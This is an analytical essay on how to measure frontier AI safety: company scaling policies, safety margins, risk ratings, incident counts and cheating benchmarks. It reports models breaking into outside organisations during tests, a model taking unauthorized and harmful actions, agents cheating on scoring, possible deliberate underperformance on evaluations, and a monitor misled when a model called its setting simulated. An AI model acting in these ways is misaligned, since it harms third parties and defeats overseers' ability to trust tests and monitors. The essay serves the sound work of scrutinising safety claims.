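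Anthropic gave several practical reasons for the change, besides its argument that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace. It had expected capability thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus toward competitiveness, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

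Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledges that readers could easily think the company had bound itself more tightly. He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work.

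If reaching a risk threshold means a pause or a very expensive safeguard, a company has a reason not to admit that it has reached it. Later events fit this argument. Less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. One case can't show that dropping the promise led to the admission, and the admission also meant less by then, because it no longer required the company to stop.

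Critics considered the change a breach of faith. In the first of two essays, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. In the second essay, he calls the new policy a plan of action and advises readers to treat nothing in it as a commitment. That advice goes somewhat too far, because Anthropic promises to publish reports and maintain its ASL-3 protections, and it can be caught breaking those promises. But the advice is a fair warning about the safety goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company says are not hard commitments.

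Those goals have had some effect, however. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished the automated attacker for its biological weapons filters almost three months early. Anthropic also keeps an archive of completed and altered goals with their original wording and target dates, so outsiders can see whether it has quietly made one easier.

Williams and Freund trace an exception to Anthropic's promise to pause back to version 1.0 of its policy, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance to help stop a reckless actor from causing an imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The wider exception was in the published policy, but Anthropic's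 list of the most notable changes in 2024 omits it. Many people understandably believed the promise was firmer than it was.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to adopt the stronger ones only if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. In a close race with careless rivals, the old exception might have led to the same decision. But Anthropic would have had to invoke that exception, and it had promised that if it did, it would make a substantial case to the US government for regulation.

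Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They see value in the new reports, and think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had doubted Anthropic would ever pause. But they note that a pause would have attracted more attention than a report admitting to high risk will. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

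Some press coverage overstated what Anthropic had decided. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy leaves Anthropic free to stop in that case, as version 3.1 says explicitly. An observer should record that Anthropic openly loosened what it must do when it reaches a threshold, and that at least one threshold was near at the time. The change removed a barrier to using safety improvements for faster development, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had used them that way, since the company kept its existing safeguards and no one has identified a release that the old promise would have prevented.

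### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both of Anthropic's main rivals had already made their commitments depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

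OpenAI's exception is easier for outsiders to check than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, because it applies after a rival's release, which is public. Anthropic's could apply while a rival was still approaching a threshold. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so observers have a specific statement to look for. They can't easily check its judgment that overall risk will hardly change, and a company under competitive pressure has a clear incentive to reach that conclusion.

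The 2025 revision also replaced OpenAI's four grades of risk with two capability thresholds, high and critical. Previously, OpenAI had to bring a model's score down to medium before deploying it. Now it may deploy a model with high capability if it decides that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The new rule isn't necessarily more lenient, but outsiders can no longer compare post-mitigation scores from one model to the next.

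Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs "critical capability levels" with recommended protections. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that some protections do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Companies have moved in opposite directions on other points. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Someone following only one of these companies could mistake its choice for an industry trend.

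When companies' rules depend on what their competitors do, one company's decision can loosen another's obligations. If a developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may invoke its exception, and Anthropic can no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so one of its two promises to delay no longer applies. Neither company would have edited its framework, so observers should record a rival's poorly protected release as a possible change in everyone's rules. A competitor's better safeguards can also tighten a company's obligations, but less strongly. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's superior safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

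## Measuring safety margins over time

A company can leave its rules and tests unchanged and still move closer to the danger they guard against. An observer can detect this by tracking the safety margin, the distance between a system's current state and the point at which its risk would become unacceptable.

### Three margins

There are three ways to measure this distance.

| Margin | What it compares | How to read it |
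|---|---|---|
| Capability margin | What a model can do, and a capability threshold | Test scores, or how confidently the company rules the threshold out |
| Safeguard margin | The effort it takes to beat a safeguard, and the effort a likely attacker can make | Attack tests, together with the company's description of the attacker |
| Risk margin | Estimated risk, and the most risk the company says it will accept | Risk Reports, and the system cards that companies publish with new models |

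A safeguard's margin can shrink even if the safeguard stays the same. Suppose a filter takes 50 hours to beat and the likely attacker would give up after 20, so the filter lasts 2.5 times as long as it needs to. If new tools halve the time needed to beat it, the ratio falls to 1.25. The margin also shrinks when a model becomes useful to a stronger attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 describes the likely users of its models for obtaining known chemical or biological weapons as individuals or small groups with limited resources. For novel weapons, the concern is better-funded groups, such as teams backed by experts. In July, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. If a later model could also help with novel weapons, those protections would have to withstand a much stronger attacker.

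A safety improvement that lowers risk and isn't used to justify faster scaling should widen at least one margin without narrowing the others. If a company doubles the effort needed to bypass its filter and changes nothing else, its safeguard and risk margins widen and its capability margin stays the same. If the company then uses the filter to justify releasing a stronger model, the safeguard margin may still look wider, but the capability margin narrows and the risk margin may return to its original size.

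Models become more capable every few months whether or not safeguards improve, so capability margins shrink at most companies most of the time. A shrinking margin is therefore evidence that a better safeguard enabled faster scaling only if the margin shrinks faster than it would have without that safeguard.

### The sixfold buffer and the European code

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, quantified the capability margin. It called for tests designed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) away from dangerous ability. The company also had to test again after each fourfold increase. A model that had just passed could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

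To set such a buffer, a company has to predict how ability grows with compute. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous tasks, and a score of 60% would mean danger. A sixfold increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 10 points, the larger model will score about 46%, which is still below 60%. If each doubling adds 20 points, it will score about 72%, so the original model was already too close to the danger threshold.

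In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it could not confidently make such predictions. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities grew smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Smooth growth has since become doubtful. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in April 2026 as several releases' worth of progress at once. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

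The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also requires a safety margin but sets no number. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to decide in advance how they will judge whether a severe risk is acceptable, and to include a margin in that judgment. The margin must suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests didn't bring out its full ability, and that the safeguards will break down or attackers will get around them.

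The European requirement covers more than Anthropic's buffer, which allowed only for growth in capability. But the requirement is hard for a company to fail, because each one chooses its own margin. The sixfold buffer was at least specific enough for Anthropic to discover that it had fallen short. Readers of a framework written for the European code should check how large each allowance is and whether it shrinks from one edition to the next.

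### When a company can no longer rule a threshold out

Without a numerical buffer, a company's stated confidence is often the best available measure of its capability margin. Anthropic's confidence that its models couldn't automate AI research fell over several releases. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it judged that the model was below its threshold for automating entry-level research. But it already knew that later models would be close, according to a company statement in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic warned that the threshold was getting harder to rule out, and it repeated the warning for Opus 4.6.

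Anthropic's confidence fell further after it removed that threshold in February 2026 and kept only a more demanding one, even though the change should have raised it. In April, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the remaining threshold with "less confidence than for any prior model", according to a system card passage quoted in a forum thread started by andsoitis. The main evidence was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to others.

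Outside testers can't repeat months of staff impressions the way they can repeat a benchmark. Anthropic's newer policy also emphasizes overall risk more, and whether a model has crossed a threshold less, according to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the same system card. This is sensible when tests no longer give a clear answer, but outsiders lose a simple yes-or-no result that they could compare between models.

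For each new model, an observer can record the company's position on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold: tests rule it out, staff judgment rules it out, the company can't rule it out, or the company treats the threshold as crossed. A move down this list from one model to the next means that the capability margin has shrunk, even if the safeguards have improved. The company may still keep its risk margin if it applies the stronger safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

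### The gap on CoBench

Test scores look more precise than statements of confidence. CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, measures how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz gives three scores from the August Risk Report. The last column compares each score with an 85% mark for full automation.

| Model | CoBench score | Gap to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 points |
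| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 points |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 22.2 points |

The gap is 12.5 points, or 36%, smaller for the unreleased Model 2 than for Mythos 5, but a forecast of when it will close depends heavily on which model the comparison starts from. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and the report covers the company's models up to July 15. If Model 2 dates from the end of that period and the gap kept shrinking at the same rate, it would close in about two months. Starting from Mythos Preview, which is older but scored higher than Mythos 5, the same method gives about nine months. The two-month forecast already looks wrong, because Zinner reports that in November, Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, was close to being able to stand in for all its research staff.

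The size of the step to Model 2 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates the model's capabilities because Anthropic had little reason to give an internal research tool a full range of general skills.

Even a perfectly accurate CoBench score would not measure risk, partly because equal gains in points can speed up research by very different amounts. Suppose research consists of equally long tasks, an AI system instantly finishes those it can do, and people do the rest. If the system's share of the tasks rises from 50% to 60%, research goes from 2 to 2.5 times its original speed, but a rise from 80% to 90% takes it from 5 to 10 times. The danger also depends on how many copies of the model Anthropic runs, what they have access to and how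 closely people check them, none of which CoBench measures.

Tests on which AI agents score highly may also omit the hardest parts of a researcher's job. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from a team based at Princeton, describes giving agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars in computing credits and six days to answer them. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they were judging. But what the agents lacked was mostly judgment, which tasks with easily checked answers barely test.

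Scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe and could deliberately do worse on them. If they did, the true safety margin would be smaller than the measured one.

### How close Anthropic came in autumn 2026

Anthropic can also meet its research threshold without replacing its researchers, if AI contributes substantially to doubling the rate of progress. By this measure, it had almost no margin left by autumn. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, based partly on benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz compares this with earlier estimates of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. The range for the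 benchmark figure was 1.5 to 2.8, so the uncertainty was much larger than the remaining distance to 2. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would easily count as a substantial contribution.

Anthropic's statements changed within days. On November 2 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5 its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its RSP, in a statement carried in full by ETV Bharat. In the Mythos 5.2 system card of November 9, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and in a filing the next day it declared the threshold met. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading.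 An observer should therefore record whether a stated margin belongs to a model or to the company.

In the filing, Anthropic also conceded that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is done. A safety buffer has to cover that delay, and faster progress uses up the buffer sooner. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective scale grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. At double the rate of progress, it lasts about five.

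### Risk ratings from February to August 2026

The risk margin takes capabilities and safeguards into account together. Anthropic's Risk Reports rate four catastrophic threats in words.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
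| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Three of the four risk ratings in Anthropic's August 2026 report were higher than in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, counts only two of these increases, in misalignment and in known weapons, where Anthropic had discovered a gap in its filters. The post describes automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" in February.

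Anthropic acknowledged a higher risk from misalignment four months before it changed the label, so a record of only the labels would date the increase too late. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible, and the February rating was nearly identical. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Anthropic officially raised the rating to "low" in August.

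Anthropic explained in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the August change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, the report's main argument still led to a rating of "very low", and the company chose the higher rating as a precaution. More uncertainty narrows a safety margin even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and its best estimate is 1 in 10,000. The margin is comfortable if the true figure could be at most 1 in 5,000, but not if it could be as high as 1 in 500.

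For known weapons, part of the apparent increase in risk came from a filter gap that already existed in February, so the February rating was too optimistic.

Nobody can calculate an offset share from these ratings because they are words, and a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that risk grew by a tenth or tenfold. The tolerance is just as vague. In February, Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Under such a test, the acceptable level of risk rises with the expected benefits, so risk can grow without the company reporting a smaller margin. The ratings do support the weaker conclusion that Anthropic's safeguard improvements over those months were not enough to keep its own risk assessment from getting worse.

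### The evidence behind the ratings

In August, Anthropic broke down the risk from each kind of misalignment into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Multiplying these can give a small number even if no single factor is tiny, but the estimates may depend on the same assumption. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. As a hypothetical example, a 1% probability of misalignment and a 10% chance that safeguards fail give a 0.1% chance of harm. If the models were good at acting covertly, those figures might instead be 5% and 80%, and the chance of harm would be 4%, or 40 times as high.

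Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model. The company had overlooked test runs in which models had unintended internet access, and found them only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's ratings more readily than with the arguments for them. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low", and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Zinner writes that in its November review, METR also accepted a low rating for research risk but criticized the public report for understating how much progress had accelerated.

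These reviews varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR (2026) had more independent evidence when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, including its own measurement of the length of software tasks the model could complete. For the November review, it also had internal data and staff interviews. METR's agreement that research risk was low is therefore stronger evidence than its agreement about misalignment, which relies mainly on Anthropic's own account.

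## Reading incident and misuse rates

Risk ratings are judgments, so an outsider might prefer to count harmful events, which should become less frequent if a safeguard upgrade lowered risk. But the number of incidents a company reports can also change for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models.

### From a count to a rate

The number of reported incidents is roughly

reported incidents = exposure × true rate × chance of detection,

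where exposure is the amount of use, runs or time over which incidents could have happened. To work out the true rate, an observer has to know the exposure and the chance of detection. The definition of an incident also has to stay the same, or the counts from two periods measure different things.

Suppose people misuse a model 1,000 times in a year and the company's monitoring catches 10% of the cases, so it reports 100. The company then installs a better filter, which cuts misuse to 500 cases, and a better monitor, which catches 40% of them. Reported misuse doubles to 200 even though actual misuse has halved. If the company had instead left the filter alone and cut its monitoring until it caught only 5% of cases, its reports would have fallen from 100 to 50 with no change in actual misuse.

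Detection can also fail completely in one part of a company's traffic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor conversations without its biological weapons filters, so those conversations added nothing to any count of blocked requests, whatever people asked in them. The American standards agency NIST searched old test records for AI agents that had cheated. It warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model's behavior.

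### The 2026 disclosures

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a report by the California television station KTVU, lists most of the dates.

| Disclosed | Developer | Affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
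| July 21 | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI later attributed it to its own models |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three organizations | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| August 5 | Meta | One company | Irregular, which ran the test, notified developers in late July |
| September | Anthropic | Further third parties | Anthropic found records that its first search had missed |
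| September 18 | Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal |

The incidents were more spread out than a chart of their disclosures would suggest. Google's cases happened in May, and Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January, but the disclosures started in July, when developers began looking for such cases. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

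The chance of detection seems to have been very low before July. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the affected organizations hadn't noticed the activity either. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

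Even a company that knows of an incident may not publish it. Irregular told developers about the problem in late July, but the public did not learn of Google's cases until seven weeks later. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as having been one of the only labs with no disclosed lapse. A tally made in August would have shown no incidents for Google, although its model had already broken into three companies. For some incidents, it is also unclear whose model was involved. In late September, the evaluator Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

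The count also depends on the unit. The events in Anthropic's July disclosure can be counted as one kind of setup error, three incidents, or six runs, four of which hit the same organization. Anthropic treats a further case separately, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. The case counts if incidents are defined by unauthorized actions, but not if they are defined by accidental internet access.

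The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2.1 per 100,000. In its later assessment, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or about 0.0008 per 100,000. The apparent rate is about 2,600 times lower, although the models' behavior is the same in both calculations. The wider search included many records where such an incident was unlikely, such as tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which the internet was open, but neither total is limited to those runs.

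Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence about how well it detects incidents. A search that missed half of all cases at random would have had only a 6% chance of finding all four. However, Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. If monitors are more likely to miss the most serious incidents, a count can understate serious harm even when the average chance of detection is high.

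These incidents can't show whether the safeguards on released products had improved, because the developers had weakened or removed those safeguards for the tests. OpenAI had intentionally reduced its models' safeguards for the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it announced a review with outside advisers after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's models ran without their usual cybersecurity filters. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The disclosures are better evidence of how the underlying models behave and how carefully companies contain their tests.

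### How much a small count can prove

If the three incidents in Anthropic's first search were independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average count is about 0.6 to 8.8. Over 141,006 runs, that means 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000, so the highest plausible rate is about 14 times the lowest.

The three incidents were closely related. All of them happened in tests built by Irregular, where the models could reach the internet, though Anthropic believed they could not. Google's cases also came from Irregular's tests, and an Irregular spokesperson said they were not "a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. If one mistake produced several incidents, it is safer to count them as one event. The 95% interval for a count of one is 0.03 to 5.6.

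The incident count can also fall sharply when a cause shared by many incidents is fixed. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side. Next year's count could therefore be zero even if the models are still just as likely to attack real targets if given the opportunity.

Comparing a fall in incidents with what chance would produce helps show whether the fall is real. For example, a company might have 10 independent incidents in the year before an upgrade and 5 in the year after, with equal exposure and detection. If the upgrade did nothing, each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to happen in either year. The probability of five or fewer happening in the second year is then the same as that of getting five or fewer heads in 15 coin tosses, which is about 15%.

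| Incidents before | Incidents after | Chance of a fall at least this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 15% |
| 20 | 10 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.7% |

A fall in the count from 40 to 20 would be hard to explain by luck, but a fall from 10 to 5 could happen with no change in the underlying rate. The smaller fall is also compatible with an upgrade that removed more than half of the harm, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the upgrade failed. An observer with counts this small should mostly ignore them and look at tests of the safeguard itself.

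### Why catastrophes supply no rate

The count of catastrophes is zero, but a few years without one rule out very little. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/*n*. Three years without a catastrophe therefore exclude only rates above one a year. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and nothing relevant could change in that time, whereas developers now replace their models every few months.

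Detecting an improvement would take even longer. Suppose an upgrade cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. An observer would need about 20,000 years of records from before the upgrade and another 20,000 from after it to expect 20 disasters in the first period and 10 in the second. Those are roughly the counts needed to distinguish a halving from luck.

Lesser incidents are more common than catastrophes, and some of them may be near misses, but their rate is a good substitute measure only if the ratio of lesser incidents to catastrophes stays constant. A safeguard can easily change that ratio. For example, a filter might stop nearly all the amateurs who ask a chatbot about pathogens but hardly any of the few experts who could use the answers. The company would then record far fewer incidents, though the chance of a catastrophe would be almost unchanged. A high incident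 rate can also lead to lower risk, since a string of embarrassing but harmless failures could prompt a company to fix the weakness that would have caused a disaster.

### Tests that fix the exposure

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the tester decides how many times each model faces the same situation. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an AI agent cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps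 Between AI Models*.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from a few unusual runs, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less reliable. A model that cheated in only one of the 25 equally weighted scenarios would score 4% if it cheated in every run of that scenario and 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of them. Adding or dropping a single scenario could therefore change the order of the best models.

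A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of such opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. Because the rate is per run, wider use can also keep the total amount of cheating from falling when the rate improves.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control over them. It also works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. These ties are a good reason to compare its results with someone else's. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gave agents ten kinds of work, from mathematics to board games, each with a planted opportunity to cheat.

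| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Between 0.7% and 9.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 did much better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both tests. GPT-6 Astra looks nearly honest on one test but cheats about half the time on the other. So a statement such as "this model cheats 5% of the time" means little without the name of the test.

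The average also doesn't show how often a particular user would encounter cheating. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of CheatBench's ten categories, but it cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks. The rate also depends on the software around the model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with the company's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Changing one sentence in the instructions for a chess task also reduced cheating sharply. A company could lower its score through changes like these without retraining the model. Such a change may be a real safeguard if customers get it too, but if only the testers do, the score is misleading.

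An older model can look better behaved than its successors partly because it is worse at finding ways to cheat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, in part because they found fewer of the planted opportunities. They were also less likely to use the ones they found, so lower skill explains only some of the difference. When cheating rises from one model to the next, observers should ask how much of the increase comes from greater skill at finding shortcuts.

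All such tests miss situations that nobody thought to include. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents it disclosed in 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts to cheat in every model it examined, and treats its detected rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. AISI adds that cheating could become more damaging even if its rate stays the same, since a more capable model may find more harmful ways to cheat.

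The most useful controlled test of an upgrade runs the same scenario on the models before and after it. Anthropic did this with a simulated version of its most worrying incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Even with only 20 runs per model, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, whereas it might take decades of real incidents to show the same improvement. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real setting for a simulation.

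### Reports of misuse

Gray Swan's cheating test and CheatBench measure what models do on their own initiative. For deliberate misuse by customers, the main public evidence comes from developers' threat intelligence reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic describes these as the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". Because Anthropic chose which cases to include, comparing their number with the number in an earlier report would reveal nothing about the rate of misuse.

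Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one customer who illicitly used a model's answers to train another. This is weaker evidence for the safeguards on those models than it may seem. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and was suspended for 19 days, so the public could use it for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days that the report covers. Attackers may also have preferred cheaper models that already worked for them. A fair comparison would require Anthropic to publish the number of cases per million conversations for each model and how closely it monitored each one.

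The reports are more informative about severity. In most of the cyber operations they describe, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of only answering questions. In one case, criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If each attacker can now reach more victims, an AI company could ban the same number of accounts every year while the harm kept growing.

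### Incident databases and reporting laws

Public databases collect incidents from many developers, mostly through news coverage. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the largest. Its entry *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) describes three flaws that security researchers discovered and Google then patched. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers actual break-ins at three organizations. Each counts as one entry, so the total gives patched flaws the same weight as actual break-ins. The total also grows when journalists pay more attention to AI. These databases are useful for finding cases and learning how systems fail, but they don't measure exposure.

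Mandatory reporting could produce more consistent counts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic reported no injuries from its 2026 incidents and found no attempt to evade oversight, so those incidents probably fell outside the definition.

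SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so even a serious incident might not be reportable if it involved a capable model trained with fewer. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, so outsiders don't yet have any figures from these reports.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports or a count of them. The public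 learned about the 2026 break-ins from the companies' statements and from journalists.

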